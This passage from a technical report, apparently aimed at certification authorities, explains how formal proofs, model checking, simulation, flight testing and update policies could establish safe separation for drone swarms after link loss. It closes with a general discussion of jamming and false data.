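| No two drones ever come closer than distance *D* | □ (distance between *i* and *j* ≥ *D*), for every pair *i*, *j* |
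| A drone that loses its link always reaches a safe state | □ (lost → ◇ safe), for every drone |
| No drone stays blocked forever | □ (blocked → ◇ ¬blocked), for every drone |

An authority should read these formulas closely, because a swarm that never takes off satisfies all three. The second has no deadline, so if the model leaves out the battery, a drone can satisfy it by reaching its safe state an hour after its battery would have run out. Replacing ◇ with "within 600 seconds" fixes that. Someone also has to define "safe", since it is unclear whether a drone hovering over a road qualifies.

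A test flight can show in an instant that a swarm violates the first property, but it can never conclusively show a violation of the third, because a drone that has been stuck for ten minutes might be about to move. Proof is therefore especially useful for finding deadlocks.

### Model checking a link-loss response

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. Suppose each drone can be in one of four states: mission, hold, return or landed. Its link has failed for good, and it follows three rules:

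1. When the link times out, it goes from mission to hold.
2. After a set wait, it goes from hold to return.
3. If the landing spot is free, it goes from return to landed.

Two drones share one landing spot. The checker starts with both on their mission, tries every possible next step and records each new combination of drone states. It reaches 15 of the 16 combinations, and two of them are dead ends in which one drone has landed and the other is waiting for the spot. The checker prints the five steps that lead to a dead end. If "safe" means landed, the design fails the second and third properties. With a second landing spot, every path ends with both drones on the ground.

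If the link can return and a holding drone then resumes its mission, the checker finds a path on which the link keeps dropping and returning, and the drone switches between mission and hold forever. Whether this is a fault depends on whether each reconnection lasts long enough for an operator to act.

The number of combinations multiplies with each extra drone:

| Drones | Four states each | Four states and 100 possible positions each | Only how many drones are in each state |
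|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 160,000 | 10 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 165 |
| 20 | 1 × 10¹² | 1 × 10⁵² | 1,771 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10²⁶⁰ | 176,851 |

Modelling realistic communication adds still more states. In a group of eight, tracking the age of each neighbour's last report, from one to five whole seconds, multiplies a drone's own states by 5⁷, or 78,125. The counts in the last column stay small because they leave out which drone is which, so they can't show how far apart two drones are.

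### What model checking found in a swarm algorithm

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a group of robots together using only short-range radio. A robot drives forward until it detects too few neighbours, then turns round. When it has regained the group, it turns in a random direction. The team wanted to prove that no robot loses the others for good, a property written in temporal logic as □◇ connected.

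The model placed the robots on a small grid whose edges wrap round. With two robots that moved at the same instant, the property held on every path. It failed when the two robots took turns or moved at their own pace. With three robots it failed in every case, even with double the radio range or a rule that each robot stay in touch with two others. In one failing path, two robots travel north together while the third goes south, loses contact after one step, then turns round and follows them at the same speed forever. A separate simulation showed the same behaviour, which was a known flaw in the algorithm.

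Dixon and colleagues considered simultaneous movement the most realistic timing assumption, because the real robots behave as if they move in step. Drones that lose their links at different moments may not move in step, so an authority should ask whether a proof still holds under a different timing assumption.

Computing time rose steeply, from less than a second for two synchronised robots to more than an hour for three on a six-by-six grid. Verification is no easier when the robots move continuously. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), the software verified one and two robots almost instantly but reached its 60-second limit in every reported run with three.

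Savas Konur, Dixon and Fisher used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to study robots searching for food. One of their models recorded only how many robots were in each state, such as resting or searching. The same approach could estimate the chance that more than three drones are still waiting to land after ten minutes. However, the model left out the robots' positions, so it couldn't show whether any would collide.

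### Proofs for any number of members

A commander may launch 30 drones and lose four, so a proof for exactly 30 is of limited use. For some systems, checking a group of a certain size, called the cutoff, shows whether a property holds for every larger group.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that in one class of system the cutoff is the number of members that the property mentions, so a property of every pair can be checked with only two members. Their example has robots moving along separate tracks, each with a position sensor that can be off by one place. The property to check is that when a robot halts, its own reading is enough to guarantee that every other robot is in the goal area. Two robots have 201 combined states, and 60 have about 4 × 10⁵⁷. A direct check of 90 robots had not finished building its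 model after an hour. The check with two robots took less than a tenth of a second, and its result holds for any number of robots.

The proof works because an extra robot can always either copy the first one or do nothing, and it never blocks the pair in question or makes them do something new. To ensure this, the method requires that the robots be identical, that every action involve either one robot alone or all of them, and that no robot respond differently to different events around it.

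Drones that avoid each other don't meet these conditions. In Horaira's simulated jams, two drones overlapped because a third left one of them no room to back away, a failure that checking two drones alone would never reveal.

Two years later the same researchers relaxed some of the restrictions. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015), robots may also interact one at a time with their surroundings, which is enough to model who is in radio range of whom. The method works like this:

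1. Keep the robots that the property mentions, and replace all the others with one abstract robot. It records which states the others occupy but not how many are in each.
2. Check the property on this small model. If it holds, it holds for every larger swarm.
3. If it fails, the cause may be behaviour that no real swarm could show. The software then looks for a cutoff by comparing the abstract model with real groups of increasing size.
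4. If it finds one, check every group size up to the cutoff.

The third step may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff. For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid, the software found a cutoff of three robots in about nine minutes. The property fails with three robots, so adding any number of robots on that grid does not fix the flaw that Dixon's team found.

This impressive result about keeping a group together doesn't extend to preventing collisions. The model had no collision avoidance, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their method can't handle it because the method assumes a finite environment. A finite grid that allows only one drone per square can't hold an unlimited number of drones.

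Other methods are better suited to a swarm that has lost its control link. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks whether any number of agents could reach a forbidden state, such as two agents in a restricted area at once. The same kind of check could cover a rule that only one drone may occupy a landing spot. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, allow for agents that behave randomly, so their method would suit a swarm whose radios lose messages. They note that no algorithm can solve every case of this problem, and offer a procedure that solves some.

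### Theorem proving for moving aircraft

In theorem proving, engineers reason with the equations of motion instead of counting states, and a program checks each step. They usually look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted action can break.

Suppose each fixed-wing aircraft reserves a disc of airspace in which it can circle at its turning radius *r*. Let *D* be the distance the aircraft must keep. While an aircraft circles, it is exactly *r* from the centre of its disc. If the centres of two discs are *C* apart, the aircraft can't be closer than *C* − 2*r*. They are therefore safe for as long as they circle if:

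*C ≥ 2r + D*

This single line covers every speed, starting point and moment. It is harder to prove that an aircraft flying freely always starts to circle before the condition fails.

André Platzer and Edmund Clarke had proved that a roundabout manoeuvre for two aircraft is free of collisions. Loos, Renshaw and Platzer extended this reasoning to any number of aircraft in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (2013). Their aircraft have no central controller, and each reserves room to circle. The proof covers an aircraft that approaches an avoidance manoeuvre in progress with no information about it. It needs no cutoff because it uses a logic in which one statement can cover all the aircraft.

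This suits link loss well because once every aircraft is circling in its own disc, they no longer need messages to stay apart. But in the model, the aircraft move in two dimensions and have accurate information about one another, so wind gusts and old reports would need extra margin. The discs also take up a lot of space. With the 71-metre turning radius from the earlier example and a *D* of 5 metres, the centres must be at least 147 metres apart, so the proof would not cover the two aircraft in that example, flying side by side 30 metres apart.

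### Neural networks, from Reluplex to 2026

Neural networks have no short equations for engineers to reason about. The best-known test case is a set of 45 small networks that engineers trained to replace the ACAS Xu tables. The networks cut the memory needed from about 2 gigabytes to 3 megabytes, but an authority would want to know whether they ever give dangerous advice that the tables would not.

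In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check properties of neural networks for collision avoidance. Each network had 300 units that output either their input or zero, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. A typical property was that the network never selects "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some properties and found inputs that violated others, though the hardest checks took many hours.

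Later tools are much faster. They calculate the range of outputs each layer could produce from a range of inputs, and split the input range into smaller parts if the result is too loose. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's international competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The ACAS Xu networks are now a small, standard benchmark for such tools.

Proving that a neural network keeps aircraft apart is harder than proving properties of its individual outputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters instead of checking one piece of advice at a time. They found collisions even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight. Proofs about single outputs therefore do not show that a drone avoids collisions, let alone that eight drones do so while reacting to one another.

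Engineers can also avoid the networks by compressing the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, as in the 2026 paper on that method. These diagrams can reproduce a table exactly. For a swarm, the run-time monitors described earlier are probably more practical, since they let engineers use an unproven network.

### The Level B project of 2025

Proving a property of an algorithm does not by itself produce the evidence that an authority expects. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) tried to do both for a single drone in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, aiming to meet the level B objectives.

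| Stage | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Alloy, a tool that searches small cases for contradictions | It found a case in which the system detected a threat but did not manoeuvre. The team rewrote two requirements. |
| Architecture | SPIN, a model checker | No violations, but some states that no run reached, which pointed to possible gaps in how the system handles threats |
| Code | Simulink generated most of the C code, and a checker called ESBMC searched it for errors such as overflows | No violations |
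| Unit tests | 44 test cases | All passed |
| Integration | Tests of the complete system | Not completed |

The method proved useful at the requirements stage. The original wording did not specify when a manoeuvre should start or which of several threats took priority. A programmer would have had to guess, and tests based on the same wording might not have caught a bad guess. But the team's reported searches covered at most five objects of each kind, so they could miss a contradiction that arises only with six or more aircraft.

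The code evidence is incomplete despite the perfect test score. In an early coverage run, the inputs exercised only 62 per cent of the statements and 39 per cent of the decision outcomes in the file that chooses manoeuvres. Level B requires tests to exercise both outcomes of every decision. Some of the untested code was support functions that Simulink had added, and the team expected more test cases to raise coverage.

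The missing integration phase matters most for a swarm, because that is when engineers put the parts together on the real computer and find out whether a position report reaches the manoeuvre software in time. Zrelli and colleagues say openly that they left this phase for later work, but their software's compliance table marks the objective for the output of integration as 100 per cent fulfilled. An authority should therefore check the evidence behind each entry in such a table.

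The project's requirements come from a NASA project for large, high-flying drones. They call for detecting cooperative traffic 20 nautical miles away and for a field of view that extends 110 degrees to each side, which leaves 140 degrees behind the drone uncovered. They also require real-time alerts to the ground station so that a person can step in, which is impossible after link loss. A swarm developer could reuse the process but would need new requirements.

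Formal methods need not take more engineering time. In *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues compared a traditional and a formal way of writing seven requirements for a safety monitor and producing 30 tests. The traditional way took 25 hours and the formal way took 19. Writing and checking the requirements took much longer with the formal tool, but it then generated the tests in under a minute. For 50 requirements, the team estimated 179 hours the traditional way and 87 the formal way. Only one engineer took part in the trial, so the finding that the formal way was faster is more reliable than the number of hours it saved.

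### How a proof fits into a safety argument

A proof is only one piece of the evidence an authority needs. Developers put the pieces together in a safety case, a structured argument that divides one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a swarm that must keep 5 metres apart for ten minutes without a control link, the smaller claims might be:

- The separation rule keeps the drones 5 metres apart if its assumptions hold. The evidence is a proof.
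- Every drone can brake at 3 metres per second squared with its heaviest payload. The evidence is flight tests.
- No drone relies on a report more than a second old. The evidence is an analysis of the software that discards old reports.
- The code follows the rule. The evidence is code analysis and tests.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers a process for building such an argument about emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between swarm members and which nobody programmed directly. The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the whole swarm, specifying the data, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the argument.

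The case study is a group of robots that store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom. Some of the requirements would translate easily to drones. One is that every robot outside the delivery area must move at least every 100 seconds, which is a version of the no-deadlock property with a deadline. Others limit the effect of faults, including the loss of drive to half a robot's wheels. Partial failures like this deserve attention because a partly failed robot can cause a swarm more trouble than one that has failed completely, according to work by Winfield and Nembrini cited in the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018).

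Testing can't supply all the evidence. For example, one requirement allows less than one high-impact collision a day in normal operation, and allows that rate to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. That is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which nobody could measure in a trial, so the developer would have to prove it or choose a requirement that tests can check. A tenth is also too few for a military swarm, because a jammer can cut off every robot's communication at once.

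Abeywickrama and colleagues choose a verification method to suit each requirement. They recommend probabilistic model checking for how long robots stay still, and simulation or physical tests for a faulty wheel, which is hard to model. This flexibility is the main strength of AERoS. However, the 2023 paper contains no worked example of the whole process, and its trials of the requirements took place in a simulated room 4 metres square. It gives developers a sensible list of what to argue, but doesn't specify how much evidence an authority should require.

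### The model is not the aircraft

An obvious objection to all these proofs is that they are about models rather than real aircraft. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, measures how much this can matter. They checked a drone's decision software against a British rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from other vehicles. In the test, an intruder approached head-on and the drone turned right.

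| Version | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| First model, in which the drone changes heading instantly | 1,129 feet |
| Corrected model, in which it turns at 0.83 degrees per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The drone kept to the 500-foot rule in all three. But if the limit had been 900 feet, a manoeuvre that broke it in the simulator would have passed in both models. Even the corrected model was 109 feet (33 metres) too optimistic. An error of that size is tolerable for one aircraft with a wide margin, but it is larger than the gap between the members of many swarms. Comparing the model with a better simulation, as this team did, is necessary, but for a tightly spaced swarm the comparison should also include measured flights.

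A second response is to check the proof's assumptions in flight. If a proof assumes braking at 3 metres per second squared, a monitor can compare each drone's commanded and actual deceleration and widen the spacing when the drone falls short. The monitor has to act while there is still margin, because the proof stops applying as soon as the assumption fails. The monitor also can't check every assumption. It can measure the age of a neighbour's last report, but not whether that neighbour could still brake hard.

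Engineers can also generate the code from the model instead of writing it by hand. Herencia-Zapana and colleagues describe tools that turn requirements written in English into temporal logic and then into monitors, which engineers can prove correct against the formulas. This removes hand translation as a source of error, but any mistake in the requirement remains. Their geofence monitor, for example, must react after three consecutive positions outside the boundary. If positions arrived once a second, a drone flying at 15 metres per second could be 45 metres outside before a correct monitor reacted.

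Checks on a model also support the generated code only to the extent that the code matches that model. In the 2025 project, the team checked the requirements with Alloy and the architecture with SPIN, but generated the code from a third model, in Simulink, which they tested by running it. Programmers then joined the generated parts by hand. The team used ESBMC to check the resulting C code directly for overflows, which helps but doesn't show that the code follows the separation rule. A developer who wants credit for a proof should be able to trace the proved rule to the lines of code that implement it, and repeat that check after every update.

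## How much simulation and flight testing is enough

A proof holds for a model, and only tests can show whether the real aircraft behave the same way. The number of tests without a failure that an authority should ask for depends on the failure rate it will accept, and rises quickly as that rate falls.

### The rule of three

Suppose separation software fails in a fraction *p* of encounters. The chance of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. After a clean run, engineers look for the value of *p* that would have made such a run only 5 per cent likely:

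*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Therefore *np* is about 3, and:

*p ≈ 3/n*

When a test produces no failures, the rule of three estimates the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, as three divided by the number of trials. In the outdoor quadrotor flights, the software detected all 140 forced conflicts, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2.1 per cent per encounter. That is still high for a swarm. If each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight met once during a flight, a 2.1 per cent failure rate would mean a 45 per cent chance of at least one missed conflict.

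| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time at 100 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 820 years |

A single failure in the series raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim then needs almost 60 per cent more tests.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative. The 140 conflicts may not be independent, since one command to the swarm could have caused eight of them. Counting each of the six full-swarm flights as a single trial gives a limit of 39 per cent. The conflicts also do not represent cases where two drones meet behind a hill while a jammer is on.

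### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

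Engineers can estimate how many bugs they must fix by extrapolating from earlier fixes, but finding those bugs could take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

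Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, a majority would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Drones in a swarm usually run copies of one program, so they are even more likely to share a fault.

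Ashmore (2014), writing from Dstl in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not everywhere, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli, whose argument concerns extremely low failure rates. An authority might accept one collision in 1,000 flights for unarmed two-kilogram drones over an empty range, and 3,000 flights without a collision could support that rate. For flights over a town, no practical number of test flights would be enough on its own.

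### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Civil collision avoidance has to meet much stricter targets, and its developers get closer to them with simulation. Katz and colleagues describe the process:

1. Engineers search radar recordings for moments when two aircraft came close. The models they prepared for ACAS X used nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States.
2. They fit one statistical model to how these encounters begin and another to how they develop from moment to moment. The models preserve links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at greater heights to fly faster.
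3. A computer draws new encounters from the models and simulates each one with and without the avoidance system.
4. Engineers count the near-collisions, using the 500-foot and 100-foot limits mentioned earlier.

The main result is the risk ratio:

*risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it*

Near-collisions are rare even in simulation. To prepare tests of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis, NASA generated about 7 million encounters between cargo drones and other traffic. One set of 1.1 million contained only 379 near-collisions. Engineers therefore use importance sampling. For example, they might simulate dangerous encounters at a hundred times their actual frequency and count each as a hundredth of an encounter.

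*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and ASTM, and results for ACAS X-type software on a hovering aircraft. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) gives the other ASTM target.

| Target or result | Encounter | Risk ratio |
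|---|---|---|
| ICAO target | Only one aircraft has a system | 0.18 |
| ICAO target | Both have one | 0.04 |
| ASTM target for small drones | Traffic that reports its position | 0.18 |
| ASTM target for small drones | Crewed aircraft without ADS-B | 0.30 |
| Vertical manoeuvres | Hovering aircraft, other has no system | 0.028 |
| Horizontal manoeuvres, as in ACAS Xu and sXu | Same | 0.172 |

The ratio varies greatly with the encounters and the available manoeuvres. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) uses a ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X with vertical and speed advice, about a thirtieth of its ratio for horizontal manoeuvres by a hovering aircraft. A published ratio therefore applies only to conditions like those simulated.

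*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) compares ACAS Xu in simulation with a controller that uses the other aircraft's intentions. In the ACAS Xu test, only one aircraft had the system, its sensors were perfect and it responded automatically. That aircraft had no near-collisions but failed to stay well clear in 12.5 per cent of encounters. With the other controller, it stayed well clear in every encounter.

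A low risk ratio can still leave a high risk if the starting risk is high. In the earlier gas-model example, eight drones had about a 0.6 per cent chance of a collision in a ten-minute flight, and 100 drones would average one collision. With a risk ratio of 0.18, the eight drones would have a collision about once in 900 flights, and the 100 drones about once in six.

Developers of ACAS Xa used flight tests to check and correct their simulation, which then supplied most of the safety evidence. They flew 279 scripted encounters, which by the rule of three could rule out only failure rates above about 1.1 per cent. Nine months of ordinary flying across the United States revealed further problems with alerts and tracking.

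Simulation results are weak evidence about anything the simulation leaves out. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have not adequately covered sensor errors and differences between pilots. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found simulated ACAS Xu encounters in which the drones swung back and forth without getting past each other, a failure that a count of near-collisions would miss.

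### What an encounter model for a swarm would need

Civil encounter models don't transfer easily to small drones, let alone to swarms. Underhill and Weinert note in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) that the standard models were inadequate for small drones below 500 feet. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) covers drones avoiding crewed aircraft but excludes drones avoiding each other.

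The volume used to define a near-collision is also too large. By the estimates in the 2023 paper on see-and-be-seen performance, 2.5 per cent of near-collisions between two conventional aircraft would be actual collisions, but at most 0.1 per cent of those between a drone and a conventional aircraft. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues propose smaller volumes for drone-only encounters, while keeping the traditional assumption that no more than about one near-collision in ten is a collision. A dense swarm would need a volume small enough that its members don't enter one another's during normal formation flight.

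The model for a military swarm would also have to include:

- **Whole groups.** Most civil simulations involve two aircraft, so they can't show a third drone blocking the escape of the other two.
- **Shared causes.** A jammer can make eight drones turn for home together, and one gust can push several off course. Drawing each drone's behaviour separately would make such events far too rare.
- **Runs of lost messages.** The simulated radio should reproduce outages of several seconds, including outages that affect every pair.
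- **Damaged members.** Some drones should brake poorly, drift or continue flying after their receivers fail.
- **The contingency actions.** The simulation should cover the return, the wait and the landing, with both training and combat settings.

Collecting the data is also a problem. Engineers testing civil collision avoidance systems can record how other pilots fly, but drones in a swarm have to avoid one another, and the software being tested determines how they all fly. A software update therefore changes both the system and the encounters it has to handle. Engineers would need to simulate every drone with its actual software and use flight logs to check the simulated wind, navigation errors and radio performance.

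### Searching for failures

Most randomly sampled encounters end safely, so engineers who only want to find faults can have a computer search for them instead. In adaptive stress testing, which developers first used on ACAS X, a program learns by trial and error which sequences of events are most likely to end in a failure.

*SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, describes a tool that searches for swarm failures by adding an "attack drone" to a simulated mission and varying where it starts and how it behaves. The attack drone can push a member back, chase it, fly between two members or herd the group, but it doesn't deliberately ram a member. A mission fails if a member of the swarm crashes or the group takes more than about twice its normal time.

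The difficult part is choosing the next test. Tools that search ordinary programs for faults usually favour inputs that run new lines of code, but swarm software repeats the same loop, so a few tests run most of its lines without showing much of its behaviour. Jung and colleagues instead measure how much each object influences the swarm. They rerun the mission with one object removed at a time, such as the attack drone, a wall or a member of the swarm, and record how far each remaining drone's path changes. Their tool then changes the test slightly if the pattern of influence is new, and more if it resembles an earlier one.

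The team ran the tool for 24 hours on each of four published swarm algorithms, with 4 to 15 drones. It produced 4,684 failed missions, which the team reduced to 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42. A version without the influence measure found fewer failures in the same time.

Some of the faults would matter after link loss. In one algorithm, the leader had no code for avoiding its followers, because the developers assumed it would always be ahead of them. When the attack drone pushed the leader back, the leader forced a follower into a wall. The team reproduced this with real drones in a laboratory. Another algorithm assigned tasks to drones that had crashed, then waited indefinitely for them to finish.

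This is strong evidence that published swarm software can contain serious design errors, but the 4,684 failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the tool deliberately searched for them. For the same reason, a day's search without a failure doesn't establish that failures are rare. An authority should ask for both a search and randomly sampled tests. *LiTelFuzz* (2024) guides its search with temporal logic, so a developer could use a similar tool to test the properties used in a swarm's proofs.

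Searches can also find faults in the underlying autopilot. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes an automated search of PX4 and ArduPilot that produced 428 possible logic flaws. People confirmed 105 distinct flaws among them. Some commands didn't check the geofence. A timing fault in PX4 could make a drone continue to its next waypoint despite an order to pause. A swarm simulation in which every drone can hold position on command would miss that fault.

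### Real computers and real radios

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with the equipment that will fly. The flight computer runs on a bench while a simulator sends it artificial sensor readings, receives its motor commands and calculates how the aircraft would move. A bench for an eight-drone swarm would have eight flight computers, and engineers could connect their radios by cable through adjustable attenuators, which weaken the signals as if the drones were moving farther apart.

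A test bench with the aircraft's real computer can reveal a calculation that finishes too late, a message queue that fills up or a link-loss timer with the wrong setting. Engineers can cut the control link thousands of times without risking an aircraft. But the computer can't run faster than real time, so 300,000 encounters of 30 seconds each would take one bench 104 days, running day and night.

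Bench tests of a radio also miss many of the problems it would have in flight. The aircraft's body may block the antenna, reflections from the ground may weaken the signal, and the drone's other transmitters may interfere with its receiver. Radio delays were far longer in the outdoor tests of the collision check than in earlier experiments with the method. Software that had worked perfectly with the shorter delays might have left the drones too little time to brake.

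*Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, by Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues, shows a better way to connect simulation and flight testing. Before simulating encounters between small drones, the team flew real transmitters and measured how often a receiver detected them at different ranges. They also examined interference from the drone's own transmitter and from a control radio, and used the measurements to build the simulated radio. In a separate six-day flight test, they demonstrated avoidance based on Remote ID broadcasts. They list difficulties including ACAS sXu's sensitivity to intermittent input and differences between off-the-shelf transmitters.

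A swarm developer could replay recorded outages in bench tests. The recordings should come from flights with the whole swarm transmitting, since two radios that work well as a pair may perform badly alongside six others.

### What survives a software update

Suppose a developer has collected all this evidence and then retrains the mission planner, leaving the separation software alone. Some of the evidence still applies:

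| Evidence | Valid after the planner changes? | Other changes that would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and climb measurements | Yes | New payload, motors or control settings |
| Radio measurements | Only if spacing, heights and message traffic stay similar | New antennas or radio software |
| Proof of the separation rule | Yes, if the planner can't bypass the rule | A change to the rule, its code or its assumptions |
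| Simulated encounters | No, but computers can rerun them | Any change in flight behaviour |
| Count of clean swarm flights | Strictly, no | Any change in flight behaviour |

The last row causes the conflict with frequent retraining. If a unit flies 200 encounters a day and installs a new planner every night, each version is replaced while its limit is still about 1.5 per cent. After a month, the unit has 6,000 clean encounters, which would support a limit of 0.05 per cent for a single version. But those encounters are spread across 30 versions, and the next one could be worse than all of them.

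Keeping the separation monitor unchanged helps because its record can build up across many planners. But a new planner could fly the drones closer together or bring them into unfamiliar situations, and the old record would no longer be representative. Developers should compare the monitor's inputs, such as closing speeds and distances to neighbours, and its number of overrides before and after each planner update.

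Regression testing means rerunning stored tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. It is good at catching old faults that return, but it can't find a new fault in a situation that no stored test includes. Swarm tests also need repeated runs because, as Jung and colleagues observed, the same test can produce different flight paths each time. It is therefore useful to compare distributions, such as the smallest separation in each of 1,000 runs of the old version and 1,000 of the new.

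The retests by Jung and colleagues show why developers must test the complete update. For one algorithm, each fix removed its target fault, but two conflicted when the team combined them. One made the drones wait for slower members, while the other made them avoid obstacles more strongly, and the swarm often got stuck. The combined version still had 104 failed runs. After the team halved some of the changes in settings, another 24-hour search found no failed runs.

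### Fast updates and incremental recertification

Safety is one reason to update quickly. Once a developer knows that a command can bypass the geofence, drones keep flying with the fault until the paperwork is finished. An enemy may also change its jamming methods faster than an authority can repeat a long test programme. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months, and engineers had to rerun expensive simulations as the logic changed. The July 2025 memo requires updates within hours, which is too little time for such a process.

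Several existing ideas could shorten testing. DO-178C lets developers analyse which parts of a program a change affects and repeat only the relevant work. A monitor built to F3269 can reduce that work further. Katz and colleagues describe surrogate models, which estimate the results of a full simulation from a limited number of runs. These can help developers choose between candidate versions, but the chosen version still needs the full simulation. Regulators also learn from aircraft in service, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre.

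For a swarm, the authority and the developer could agree in advance how much testing each type of update needs. A planner update might need the stored tests, a few hours of failure search and 300,000 simulated encounters. A computing cluster running about ten encounters a second could finish them overnight, in about eight hours. The result would support a 1-in-100,000 limit only within the simulation, so the first flights should be over an empty area, with the control link available and the monitor recording every override.

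Changes to the separation rule, the link-loss timers or the return heights should also require bench tests and a short series of flights with the link switched off. New radios or airframes would need fresh measurements. This would let a force update its search and route-planning software almost daily, while changing the collision avoidance software perhaps a few times a year. If a developer puts both jobs in one neural network and retrains it every night, they can't be updated separately, and the authority would have to treat each night's version as a new system.

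## Jamming, false data and induced faults

An enemy will look for encounters that the tests left out. Random faults are rare and mostly independent. If eight drones each lose their satellite position independently once in 1,000 flights, all eight will lose it together about once in 10²⁴ flights. A jammer can cause that in a second and repeat it the next day. If a software fault occurs once in 100,000 encounters in ordinary flying, an opponent who learns what triggers it can cause it in every encounter and use it against the whole swarm.

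Safety engineers normally weigh how bad a failure would be against how often it happens. Nobody can measure a rate for attacks, because it depends on what the enemy decides to do. For a wartime clearance, it is more sensible to assume that the attack happens and estimate how much separation the swarm would lose.

| Attack | Effect on separation | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Position reports stop for many pairs at once, or satellite positions disappear | Onboard sensors, a backup link that doesn't use radio, stored heights |
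| False satellite positions | The true gaps differ from the ones the software calculates | Comparison with other sensors and with distances to neighbours |
| False messages from a compromised member | Neighbours avoid the wrong place or disagree about a shared plan | Signatures, voting, discarding extreme values |
| Induced faults in hardware or sensors | A drone stops flying the way its neighbours' software expects | Different kinds of sensor, a backup controller, wider spacing |

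### Jamming

A jammer works by being stronger at the receiver than the signal it is blocking. In open air, received power depends on the transmitter's power *P* and its distance *d*:

*received power ∝ P/d²*

Suppose a drone's operator is 5 kilometres away with a 1-watt transmitter, and its nearest neighbour is 50 metres away with a 0.1-watt one. A 10-watt jammer is also 5 kilometres away, and all the radios use the same band and similar antennas. At the drone, the jammer's signal is ten times stronger than the operator's, but the neighbour's is 100 times stronger than the jammer's. The control link would probably fail while the inter-vehicle link kept working.

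If the drones spread out to 500 metres apart, the neighbour's signal is only as strong as the jammer's, and the inter-vehicle link may also fail. The same happens if they stay close together but fly to within 500 metres of the jammer. A tight formation therefore protects the radio network but leaves the drones less room to recover when something else goes wrong.

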